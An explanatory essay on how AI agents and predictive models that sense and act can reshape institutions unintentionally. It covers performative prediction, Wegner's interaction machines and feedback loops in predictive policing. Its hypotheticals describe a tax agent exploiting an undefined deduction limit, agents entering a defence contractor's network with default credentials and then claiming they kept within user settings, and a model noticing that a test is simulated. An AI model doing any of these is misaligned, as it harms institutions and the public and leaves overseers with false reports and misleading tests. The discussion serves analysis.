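# How AI systems that sense and act within laws and institutions can change their surroundings in ways nobody intended

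## What the claim says and how it can be tested

An embedded AI system receives information from its surroundings while it runs and can act on those surroundings. Examples include a program that monitors a stock market and places orders, and a language model that reads a company's incoming mail and sends the replies. (Engineers also use the phrase in a different sense, for AI software on a chip inside a device.) A simple processor is a program that turns a fixed input into an output by set steps and then stops, as payroll software does when it calculates a month's wages.

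The claim is that embedded AI systems may learn things their makers did not plan for, and that what they then do may change the world they work in, including its laws and institutions. A simple processor seems unable to do this because it receives only its input. Even if the claim is true, we would still not know how much of the effect comes from the system's intelligence and how much from what people have connected it to and how far they defer to it.

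A system's access is the set of channels through which it can observe or affect something, such as a camera, a database, a web browser or a court's filing portal. Its authority is the weight that people or institutions give its output. A score has a lot of authority if a debt notice goes out whenever the score is high. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions, often through software tools. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of "agent" from computer science, all of which include the ability to interact with an environment and have effects in it. One of them, from 1997, adds that an agent acts "so as to affect what it senses in the future". This definition includes a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's output alters the surroundings that supply its later input.

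Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate the difference access makes with two financial systems, one that can only recommend trades and one that executes trades worth millions of dollars by itself. The difference shrinks if the client approves every recommendation unread, because the first system then has the authority to decide trades in practice. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework covers such cases with a category of "mediated" environments, in which a system reaches the outside world only through people. They rate comprehensive control of these environments as highly as intermediate control over physical things.

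### Wiener's warning of 1960

The worry predates these systems. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) attacked the popular view that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that people can therefore interrupt it whenever they like. He cited as evidence a checkers program that adjusted its strategy using records of past games and beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Automation was spreading fast at the time. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, counts seven general-purpose digital machines in American manufacturing in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later.

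Wiener argued that a person controlling a machine needs information about what it is doing early enough to act on it. He compared an operator without this information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine trained on a war game may win on points by sacrificing the nation's survival. Wiener therefore advised that anyone starting a machine they cannot interrupt in time should first check that its goal is the one they want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

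Arthur Samuel, the computer scientist who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. He insisted that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", malfunctions aside, and that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). This is hard to dispute for a simple processor, but a system that takes in information as it runs gets some of its input from people and places the programmer never dealt with, so Samuel's statement is no longer enough to determine who is responsible for what comes out.

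### The claim, link by link

The claim has six parts: the system gains access to information, it forms a usable picture of its surroundings, it acts through some channel, the surroundings change, nobody intended the change, and prediction and control become harder. Any one of these can be false while the others are true, so showing that a system can model a tax office, for example, does not prove that it will alter one.

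A program can compute a tax bill from a form. A taxpayer enters an income and two dependants, and the program applies the rates and prints the amount owed. The same form will produce the same amount tomorrow. The program has access only to the form and has no model of the tax office. Its only output is the printed amount.

Now suppose an accountancy firm gives the job to an agent and tells it to keep clients' tax low and stay within the law. The agent can read the tax code, log in to the filing portal and see how the tax office responds to each return. The code lets people who work from home deduct "reasonable costs" but doesn't define reasonable. In practice, the office sends a letter about claims above $1,500 and lets smaller ones through. No document gives that figure, but the agent can infer it from several thousand returns and the replies to them. The agent therefore has access to information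 that neither the firm nor the office thought of as information. The link would fail if the replies went to a clerk's inbox that the agent couldn't read.

An agent's picture of its surroundings can be very simple and still be usable. The agent does not need to understand taxation as an accountant does, as long as it has found a regularity it can act on. If the tax office chose returns to check at random, there would be no regularity to find, and this link would fail however capable the agent was.

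The agent then begins to claim $1,450 for every client who has ever used a laptop in the kitchen. Whether it can do so depends partly on its access, meaning whether it files the returns or only drafts them, and partly on its authority. An accountant who reads each draft will strike the claims out, but if she signs drafts without checking them, the claims go to the tax office with her professional standing behind them.

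A few hundred such claims will go unnoticed among millions. If fifty firms run the same agent, revenue falls, the office lowers its threshold to $800, and people with honest claims start to receive letters. The agent's surroundings have changed, and the change affects the agent in turn, because it also learns from those letters and can now search for the new threshold.

In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, reward hacking means scoring well on a measured target while defeating its purpose. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) observe that regulations resemble reward functions because they set measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions but leave much of their purpose unstated. When a system exploits that gap by staying formally within a rule while defeating its purpose, as the tax agent did with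 the deduction, they call it societal hacking. They also warn of a slower loop, in which developers train the next model on the results of deployment and so reinforce whatever exploits succeeded. The tax agent, however, can learn the threshold from its own records without retraining.

The link that is easiest to assume without checking is that unintended changes make prediction and control harder. An unintended change may be simple to foresee and easy to fix. For example, the office might end the trouble by defining "reasonable costs" in one paragraph. Control is harder only if each repair sets off a new search, if the damage is done before anyone notices, as Wiener feared, or if nobody can tell which system did what. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the last difficulty with a hypothetical case. A user in 2030 accepts an assistant's offer to speed up a home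 internet connection. Seventeen copies of the assistant work on it alongside agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using nearby access points, including a defence contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the others report that they kept within the user's settings.

### Three senses of "unintended"

An outcome can be called "unintended" because nobody instructed it, nobody foresaw it, or nobody endorses it, and the same event can be unintended in one sense and intended in another. The agents' use of a contractor's network was unintended in the first sense, since nobody told them to use it. Wiener's factory owner did instruct the machine to make as many bottles as possible, but he failed to foresee the glut and would not have endorsed it. Liu and colleagues did not instruct their models to look for loopholes, but they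 built the simulated rules to find out whether the models would exploit loopholes, so they can hardly have been surprised. In the tax case, a partner at the firm may have guessed what would happen and kept quiet, and the clients, who pay less, may welcome the result.

Because "intention" has so many meanings, it is easy to pick one after the fact. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes this point about "misalignment", the usual term for an AI system's departure from what people want of it. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and the word may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Unless someone specifies which of these counts, independently of the outcome, almost any harm can later be called "unintended", and the label explains nothing because no result could contradict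 it.

Großmann compares this with negligence law, where a court judges an action by what was knowable at the time and not simply by how it turned out. He imagines an AI system in 2000 that invents the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Judged by the knowledge and aims of 2000, the system did nothing wrong. If Transformers later contributed to some severe harm, a test based on consequences alone would classify the system as misaligned years after it had done its work. Such a test would also miss a system that departed from its users' aims but by luck hurt no one.

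Großmann's argument also applies to changes in laws and institutions. An unintended change is therefore a change in the surroundings that falls outside what the system's developers and users intended, judged by aims set before the event. These aims can be found in contracts, design documents, test plans and the instructions given to the system. If the accountancy firm agreed with its clients to claim only costs with receipts, the kitchen-laptop claims fall outside that agreement, regardless of what anyone says later.

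The rule's drawback is that most aims are never written down. The user with the slow connection had formed no view about the neighbours' networks. It seems fair to assume that people don't want to commit federal crimes, but that is an inference, and each such inference reintroduces some hindsight. Aims also change. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for cases in which a system's actions influence the preferences by which people later judge it. The concept is related to performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the outcome it predicts. Clients who have enjoyed three years of generous deductions may come to regard them as normal. A statement of aims therefore needs to record who made it and when.

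### The rival explanation

On a less dramatic account, the tax agent's results came from the access and authority it was given, and its intelligence added little. The firm gave the software the password to the filing portal, and an accountant signed its work without reading it. A simple script that tried a range of deductions and kept the largest one that drew no letter from the tax authority would have found the same threshold.

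The bill calculator gives the view some support. Suppose its programmer enters a wrong rate and the tax office treats its figures as final. A million people receive incorrect bills, some borrow to pay them, and the courts fill with appeals. Nobody intended this, and the program sensed nothing, so large-scale unintended change does not require an embedded system. The claim about embedded systems must therefore be that sensing and learning cause more unintended change, or kinds that are harder to predict.

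In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", divide "intelligence" into capability and power, and expect people and organisations to keep most of the control even over advanced AI. They are arguing against the idea that superintelligent machines would make human labour superfluous, but the division is useful here too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's observation that the profile of a single model "may vary hugely" with its environment and tools also supports it. Wiener's case rested partly on speed, which is separate from both access and intelligence. He thought machines could act too fast for humans to control without surpassing human intelligence in any way. Großmann agrees that people and institutions stand between AI and its effects, but objects that institutions themselves adapt to new capabilities and incentives,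 which can create new risks.

The rival explanation predicts that if a simple rule replaces a capable model while access and authority stay constant, the unintended change should stay about the same size. If the capable model stays but its access is cut, the change should shrink. However, systems can gain access that people did not give them. In the home-network story, nobody granted the agents the contractor's connection; they identified a known weakness and entered default credentials. Counting that connection simply as "access" would hide whatever skill went into obtaining it. A fair test therefore has to count the access people granted separately from the access a system acquired for itself. It has to make the same distinction for authority, which people may extend to a system because it has seemed clever.

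No single kind of evidence can settle this. Theory can show that an effect follows from stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Experiments come closest to the test just described, because a researcher can change the model while keeping its access the same, but somebody has to construct the surroundings. Liu and colleagues keep the simulator that determines the results of each action fixed, and their simulated institutions respond only by adding patches to the rules. A real tax office might also sue, or do nothing for years. Field studies and official inquiries examine real institutions and losses, but mostly involve algorithms far simpler than a language model, so they are better evidence about the effects of a system's authority than of its intelligence. Incident reports, such as those on the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026, establish that something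 can happen when a system has live access. They can't show how often it happens, because uneventful runs are seldom reported. The company that built the system also often writes the report. Court and agency records are dated, so they are the best place to look for what people intended before an event, but they cover only the disputes that somebody chose to bring.

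## Theory: what sensing adds to computation

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. The tape holds all of the machine's input when it starts and the answer when it stops. Such a machine computes a mathematical function, a rule that pairs each finite input with one output. Payroll software also computes a function. According to the Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following fixed rules. The thesis originally concerned human computation, as *The Church-Turing Thesis* notes, and it made no claim about machines that interact with their surroundings.

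### Wegner's interaction machines

In 1997 Peter Wegner, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued that Turing's model leaves out most of what computers had come to do. An airline reservation system, for example, never has its whole input, because requests keep arriving from people reacting to the seats it has just offered them. *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation* describes ordinary algorithms as working in a "closed-box fashion", from an input settled at the start to an output available at the end, whereas in an interactive system "output can influence later input". Wegner used the term "interaction machine" for a Turing machine that can also receive and send symbols while it works, and claimed that no ordinary Turing machine can reproduce its behaviour.

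Suppose someone tries to write the machine's complete input on a finite tape. The person or system interacting with the machine can wait until the tape is finished and then send one more symbol. No finite tape can hold the complete input, so a function has no finite input to act on.

A payroll program is a single function *f* with output *f*(input), but describing an interactive system takes two functions. After *t* inputs the system's output is *o*ₜ = *f*(*i*₁, …, *i*ₜ), and the next input is *i*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ), where *g* describes how the surroundings respond. *On the Executability of Interactive Computation* (2016) presents van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's more careful model of the same situation, in which a component that follows a deterministic program exchanges an endless stream of symbols with an unpredictable environment.

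Wegner gives the example of a person who knows nothing about chess but plays two masters at once by copying each master's moves onto the other's board, and so wins half the games. Neither master can tell that the skill comes from the other. A program could do the same without any intelligence, by repeating whatever it receives. Wegner took this as evidence of how powerful interaction is, but admitted that such a machine depends entirely on outside resources. The example also fits the rival explanation, that an embedded system's results come mainly from its access to outside resources, because the copyist would lose every game without the second board.

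### Why the extra power disappears

Other computer scientists soon objected. In *Why Church's thesis still holds*, Prasse and Rittgen (1998) concluded that interaction machines "cannot compute non-recursive functions", meaning functions that no Turing machine can compute.

Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation?*, argue that typing input to a computer as it runs adds no computing power. Their example uses a teletype, a device from Turing's time that could punch every keystroke onto paper tape. Suppose people spend years teaching a computer through its keyboard while the teletype records everything they type. If an identical computer later reads the tape, it passes through the same states and prints the same outputs, although all its input comes from a tape, as in Turing's 1936 model. Cockshott and Michaelson also point out that Turing's 1950 test has a computer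 answering typed questions, and that Turing saw no need to invent a new class of machine for it.

The recording argument is sound, but the tape exists only after the interaction has taken place, and it records only one course of events. If the first computer had printed something different in its second week, its teachers would have typed something different back, and the tape doesn't contain those replies.

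The University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, an unsigned set of comments for students, states the objection most generally. If we model both of two interacting agents, we have an ordinary algorithm with two parts. We get an "interaction machine" only by leaving one agent out of the model and calling it the environment. In the notation above, anyone who has both *f* and *g* can run them together as one program that needs no outside input. Aaronson makes a similar objection more bluntly in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*. He imagines a career spent arguing that Turing's theory fails because Turing machines can't toast bread. He replies that nobody said they could without "suitable peripherals", and he thinks the same applies to interaction.

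In *Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines*, Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin offer a proof that a chain of very simple machines can recognise any set of words, including sets that no Turing machine can recognise. Each machine accepts one word and passes every other word to its neighbour. The chain needs one machine for each word in the set, so it may be infinitely long. Someone would have to know which words belong to the set before assembling the chain, so the proof assumes the answer that the chain is supposed to compute. The proof also has little to do with sensing, because the chain receives a single input at the beginning, as Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin acknowledge.

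### The half of the description that the designer lacks

Only the part of Wegner's argument about the designer's knowledge still holds. The loop made of *f* and *g* may be an ordinary computation, but the designer of an embedded system has written only *f*. A Turing machine could have done everything the tax agent computed. But the agent used a fact about the tax office that was missing from its program, so its designer could not have predicted its claims from the code alone.

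Cockshott and Michaelson accept a version of this and quantify it. They imagine a computer with a blank disk and a start-up chip that holds 2¹⁹ bits, or 64 kilobytes. If the program on the chip never reads a keyboard, a network or a CD, everything it writes to the disk and sends out contains at most 2¹⁹ + 1 bits of information, however long it runs. (They measure information by the length of the shortest program that would produce the same data, and the extra bit records whether the blank disk began as zeros or ones.) This limit no longer applies once the program reads from outside. To this extent, they grant that Wegner's distinction has "some practical validity". The Edinburgh comments likewise call it "clearly interesting" to study systems that we can only partly model because of what they interact with.

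Ammon's *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) makes a similar qualification. It argues that some systems can exceed any Turing machine specified in advance, but the argument applies only to systems that are not isolated and can change their own descriptions through contact with their environment. The condition "in advance" matters because a designer who must commit to a description before the system interacts with its environment is in a weaker position than an observer who writes one afterwards.

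Wegner's theory can explain why an embedded system surprises its makers, but it applies equally to a bank account, whose balance depends on deposits and withdrawals that the bank's software doesn't control. The theory doesn't distinguish a system that merely receives unforeseen values from one that finds a use for them. It does suggest a limit on proving that a system is harmless, since a proof about *f* alone can't cover every possible *g*.

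### Cariani's classes of device

Peter Cariani was interested in which facts a device can register. Cariani (1998) divides a device into sensors, effectors (the parts that act, such as wheels or a gripper) and a coordinating part that connects what the device senses to what it does. He classifies devices by which of these parts can change with experience.

In a fixed device, none of them can. Most production-line robots are fixed, and they do well because their surroundings are fixed too. A learning device keeps the sensors and effectors that its designer gave it but changes the connections between them. Bird, Layzell and colleagues, in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, give the example of a Khepera, a small research robot with eight infrared sensors, eight light sensors and two wheels. Fitted with a gripper, one Khepera learned to tell objects it could lift from those that were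 too heavy, using only their size. A sensor-building device can go further and make new sensors or effectors. Bird and colleagues compare a device's basic sensations and actions to letters: a learning device spells new words with the alphabet it has, while a sensor-building device adds letters. (Cariani's own diagram has a fourth type, in which all of the hardware can adapt.)

Learning can't make up for a missing sensor. Cariani illustrates this with a machine that has to sort As from Bs using two measured features. No straight line on a graph of those features separates the two letters, but adding a third feature, whether the letter is plain or outlined, makes the task easy. If the features provided don't contain the necessary information, no amount of computation on them will recover it, and a human designer has to notice the problem and supply better features.

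A sensor-building device can find the missing feature itself. Cariani says this gives it "a degree of epistemic autonomy relative to its designer" ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"). The designer no longer has to foresee which features will matter, and the device may define the problem in terms the designer never thought of.

Both kinds of adaptation make a device harder to predict. To predict a learning device, an observer needs to know its history as well as its present input. For a device that builds its own sensors, even a complete history of the inputs the observer knows about may not be enough, because the device may now sense something the observer didn't record. For example, someone who logs every keystroke can't fully predict a machine that has started responding to the temperature of the room.

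A system can also get new information without building a sensor. Cariani lists two easier methods that leave the original sensors unchanged. One is prosthesis, which places a tool between the sensor and the world, as a Geiger counter turns radiation into audible clicks. The other is active measurement, which means acting on something and observing the response, as a child pokes an object to see whether it moves.

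### Pask's electrochemical ear

Cariani knew of only one artificial device that had built its own sensors. Gordon Pask, a British researcher in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, made it by putting small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and connecting them to a limited supply of current. Iron came out of the solution and formed a thread where the current between electrodes was strongest. A thread conducts better than the liquid around it, so it tends to carry more current and keep growing. Threads that carried no current dissolved. Because the supply was limited, the threads competed for it, and over time a stable network could form.

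Pask trained the network by increasing the current whenever it did what he wanted. Extra current allowed more growth, but he never specified its form. The threads were sensitive to vibration, temperature, chemicals and magnetic fields as well as electricity, so any of these could become an input if responding to it brought more current.

Bird and Di Paolo, in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, date the best-known trial to a night in 1956 or 1957. Pask and his collaborator Stafford Beer lowered a microphone from an upstairs window into Baker Street in London to pick up the dawn traffic. Pask watched the dish and announced that it was growing an ear. In further experiments, a network first responded to a 50 Hz tone and, with more training, could distinguish it from a 100 Hz tone. Bird and colleagues say the training took about half a day. Pask also grew networks that could detect magnetism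 and differences in acidity.

The story of the first night comes from Beer's recollections, published in 2001, and he couldn't remember exactly how they had rewarded the dish. Pask's 1959 paper is the better source for the work with tones. Even if we accept all of it, Pask wanted the dish to respond to sound and rewarded it with current for doing so. The result was therefore intended, although he hadn't planned how the dish would produce it.

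### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a clearer case of an unplanned result. Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Oscillators normally rely on capacitors for their timing, and he wanted one without them. He used ten transistors on a board of programmable switches that a computer could rewire in under a millisecond. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, generated wiring patterns, tested each one on the real board and recombined those with the best scores. The target frequency was 25 kHz, or 25,000 cycles per second.

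Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so at first the algorithm had nothing to select. To get it started, Layzell also rewarded the strength of the output signal, even if the signal was only noise. Of 20 runs, 10 produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored highly without oscillating stably. Their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell suggest that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The signals were steady enough to earn a good score during the two-thousandths of a second in which the computer took its measurements. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, connected to an open switch with a very high electrical resistance. As a check, the experimenters observed the circuits as a person's hand came close to the board. The output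 voltage rose in many of the non-oscillating circuits, as it should with such a sensitive input.

Layzell clearly did not intend to make a radio. It is also a case of reward hacking, since the circuits were useless as oscillators. When Bird and colleagues described the experiment again, an editing error changed their text to say that "we" had achieved the aerial. The journal later printed a correction crediting the circuits.

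It is hard to attribute much of this result to intelligence, because ten transistors have no model of radio or anything else, and the genetic algorithm received only a score. Access alone doesn't explain it either, because an ordinary circuit could have sat in the same room for years without becoming a receiver. The radio also needed a process that tried many variations and kept whatever scored well. Through that process, the circuits acquired a radio channel that nobody had deliberately given them, using parts that were on the board for other reasons.

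The experiment also shows how fragile such discoveries can be. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had come to depend on the oscilloscope measuring them and failed without it. Replacing the transistors in a circuit with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30 percent.

Bird and Layzell conclude that simulating the evolution of a new sensor is "practically impossible", because a programmer has to specify every channel through which the simulated device can interact with its surroundings. If they are right, a simulated test can reveal unexpected uses of the channels its builder included, but even with more computing power it can't reveal the use of a channel its builder never thought of.

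### From circuits to language models

Bird and Layzell name three conditions for a device to develop new sensors: it must be in the physical world, its basic parts must have no fixed function, and those parts must respond to many kinds of stimulus. Conventional digital design works against the last two. Engineers group transistors so that each output settles quickly at high or low, and other engineers can then treat the group as a logic gate and ignore its physics. A language model running on such chips receives text as a sequence of symbols from a fixed list, so we should not infer from these experiments that it might develop a new sensor. Pask's dish and Layzell's circuits also did not change laws, markets or institutions. They are much more relevant to how a system gains information than to what happens after it acts.

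In Cariani's scheme, a language model by itself looks most like a learning device. Training changes how it responds to symbols but doesn't add new ones. Cariani does allow that a nervous system can build new "internal sensors" by reorganising its connections, and a model might be said to do something similar when it forms new categories during training. But his account relies on an internal medium that preserves much of the physical richness of the outside world, and it is doubtful that text does. Bird and colleagues call it "undecided and controversial" whether a purely computational process can produce new basic elements.

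Agents complicate this classification because they have tools. The tax agent used active measurement when it learned how the office behaved by seeing which returns drew a letter. An agent that can write and run programs also has something close to prosthesis, since it can write a program that turns a camera feed or a database into text. Such programs are Aaronson's peripherals, and they count as access in the sense used here. A developer can list an agent's tools, but if one of them is a web browser, the developer can't tell from the list what the agent will be able to find out.

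Even without tools, a model may receive more information than anyone meant to give it. For example, a user might ask for help with a letter about council tax, spell "colour" with a *u* and complain that the clocks went back on Sunday. The user hasn't mentioned a location or date, but the message suggests Great Britain in late October or early November. The model needs no new sensor to infer this, because it can use a regularity in the text that the developer never listed as an input. Similarly, if the invented emails in a test set in a simulated office differ from real correspondence in some consistent way, the model has evidence that the office isn't real. If it acts on that evidence, its behaviour in the test becomes a poorer guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

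Cariani's point about missing features implies a limit on what a model can infer from a message. If users in Leeds and Cardiff would have written exactly the same message, no model, however capable, can tell from the message which of them wrote it. Within that limit, researchers can't predict from theory how much a particular model will infer, so they have to measure it. A raw accuracy score can be misleading. If a third of the users in a sample live in London, a program that always answers "London" will be right a third of the time without inferring anything. Comparing the accuracy of a weak model and a strong one on the same messages would be more informative.

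## Theory: predictions that change what they predict

A system can change its surroundings without controlling any part of them if people read its output and act on it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast may respond in ways that make it wrong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, describes how Herbert Simon, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, answered him in separate 1954 papers by proving that a published forecast can alter the outcome and still come true.

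Suppose a candidate will get 60 percent of the vote if the polls forecast a tie. For every point the forecast is above 50, she loses a quarter of a point because some supporters decide they don't need to vote. If a pollster publishes a forecast of 60 percent, she gets 57.5 and the forecast is wrong. A forecast of 58 percent lowers her vote by two points, to 58, so it is correct.

Such a forecast exists whenever the voters' response has no sudden jumps. We can see why on a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, both running from 0 to 100 percent. At a forecast of 0 the result can't be lower than the forecast, and at 100 it can't be higher. An unbroken curve between those ends must meet the diagonal line where result and forecast are equal somewhere along the way. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani used general theorems of this kind from topology.

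The curve may meet the diagonal more than once. If voters like to back a winner, forecasts of 40 and 60 percent might both come true, so a pollster whose forecasts are always right may still have decided the election. Even with the proofs, nobody can find a correct forecast on the graph without knowing how voters will respond.

### Stable and optimal models

An ordinary predictive model learns from past cases on the assumption that future cases will follow the same pattern. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They write θ (theta) for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once people use the model with those parameters. They call D the distribution map. Like the function *g* in the account of interaction machines, it describes how the surroundings respond and is usually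 unknown to the model's owner.

Their main example is a bank that charges a high interest rate to applicants its model rates as risky. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, so some of these applicants default because of the prediction. In their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that the bank could allow for this by including the interest rate among the model's inputs. It is harder to allow for customers who learn which payment patterns improve their rating and change their own to match.

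The performative risk of a model is its average error on the cases that its own use brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here z is a single case, ℓ (the loss) measures how badly the model does on it, and E stands for the average. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. A stable model is the best one for the data it has produced, so retraining it on those data gives the same model. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that an owner can check whether a model is stable by looking at that model alone, but to check whether it is optimal, the owner would have to know how every other model would have done on the data it would itself have produced.

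Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose that, after a certain signal, the chance of heads is 70 percent if the forecast for heads is 50 percent, and rises by a fifth of a point for each point the forecast exceeds 50. (After the opposite signal, the same holds for tails.) A forecaster who has seen the coin only when no forecast exceeded 50 will predict 70 percent, which makes the true chance 74 percent. The stable forecast is 75 percent, because it produces a chance of 75 percent. But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 83 percent, although heads then come up only 77 percent of the time. Overstating the odds reduces the error because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

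This is a small case of steering. A designer who tells a system to minimise its error on the data it will face unintentionally rewards it for making those data more predictable. Retraining doesn't create this reward, because each round treats the latest data as fixed. In the coin example the two forecasts are close, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that stable models can be far from optimal.

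Influence of this kind also makes a model's track record hard to interpret. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two uses of prediction in hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then counts as a correct prediction. If another model predicts that a discharged patient will soon return, the hospital may arrange extra care that keeps the patient well. That prediction counts as an error, so the second model would appear less accurate than the first.

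### When retraining settles

Most organisations deal with changing data by retraining their models on recent cases. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, γ measures how strongly convex the loss function is, and β limits how quickly the loss function's gradient can change.

The symbol ε (epsilon) measures how strongly the surroundings respond. When the parameters change by one unit, the distribution of cases moves by at most ε, measured by the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one heap of data into another. The slope of the loss changes by at most β (beta) when the parameters or the data change by one unit, so a small β rules out abrupt changes in slope. The loss curves upwards by at least γ (gamma), so a large γ means that it has a sharply defined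 minimum.

The proof takes two models and retrains each on the data it has produced. After one round, the distance between them is at most εβ/γ times the distance before. If that factor is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero over repeated rounds, and retraining approaches the same model from every starting point.

The following example adapts one from their proofs. A video platform predicts how many minutes visitors will spend on a video, and its staff feature the video more prominently when the prediction is higher. Visitors watch for 10 + εθ minutes on average, where θ is the prediction. At each retraining, the platform sets θ to the last average, which minimizes squared error on the latest data. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1.

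| Retraining | Prediction when ε = 0.5 | Prediction when ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 22 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 74.4 |

With ε = 0.5, the gap between the prediction and 20 halves each time. At 20 the prediction is exactly right, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, but visitors now watch for twice as long as they would without it. Someone who saw only the final figures would find an accurate model and no sign of its influence. With ε = 1.2, each increase is 1.2 times the one before, and the prediction grows without limit. Real viewing time can't, because a day has only 24 hours, so the formula would eventually stop describing the visitors.

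The surroundings may also respond in jumps, which the condition rules out. Perdomo and colleagues give a case in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Something similar could happen after a concert if a navigation program sends the first group of drivers down a back road, finds it jammed, and sends the next group down the main road.

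Retraining may still settle when the condition fails. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using 18,357 borrowers sampled from a public data set, and let applicants adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. Full retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small, but not when it was large. A gentler method, which adjusts the model one small step at a time, also settled for small values of ε, even though none of the values they tried met the theorem's condition for that method.

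A more serious limitation, if we want to apply the theory to laws and institutions, is that D has no memory. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, the surroundings in the basic theory respond to every model as if it were the first. If the platform went back to its original prediction, visitors would go back to their original habits. A legislature that has amended a statute because of a model's effects won't restore the old one when the owner switches the model off. (Researchers have since developed versions with memory.)

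### The urn model of predictive policing

A prediction can also affect which events people record. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), which examines programs that use past crime data to decide where to send patrols. Their main example is PredPol, a program used in Los Angeles and other American cities. It treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, in that each recorded crime temporarily raises the expected crime rate in the same area.

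Their model has one police officer, two neighbourhoods called A and B, and an urn of red and black balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in A, and each black ball for one in B. Every day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. The officer goes to A if the ball is red and to B if it is black. Another ball of the same colour goes into the urn only if the officer finds a crime there.

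The model assumes that police records are accurate wherever the officer goes. If A has a crime rate of 10 percent, the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to A. The model includes no false reports or prejudice.

Suppose both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, so that patrols should be split evenly. The urn settles on a split, but chance and the starting balls determine which one. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, from nearly all patrols in A to nearly all in B. A neighbourhood that happens to get more visits in the first weeks produces more records, and those records lead to more visits.

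Now let the crime rate be 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B. A proportional split would send 52 percent of patrols to B, but under the urn model B's share moves towards 100 percent, because the number of new balls of each colour depends on the crime rate multiplied by the number of visits. While the urn is evenly mixed, red and black balls arrive in the ratio 10 to 11. Once the urn has that ratio, B gets more visits as well as more crimes per visit, and new balls arrive in the ratio 100 to 121. Crimes in A go unrecorded on days when the officer is in B. The totals are therefore misleading even though each record is true, because they reflect where the officer went as well as how much crime there was.

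This process can be very slow when the rates are so close. If the two counts start out equal, the count for A has to grow about a thousandfold before B receives two-thirds of the patrols. The process was faster in Ensign and colleagues' simulations with data from Oakland, California, where the differences were larger and the urn gradually lost old balls. Within 1,000 simulated days, every patrol was going to the neighbourhood with the most recorded crime. Estimates of drug use would have justified sending 57 percent of patrols there in one comparison and 61 percent in another.

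They also simulated PredPol itself. Its allocation of patrols varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the right level. The urn model therefore explains one way such a program can go wrong, but doesn't reproduce PredPol's behaviour in detail.

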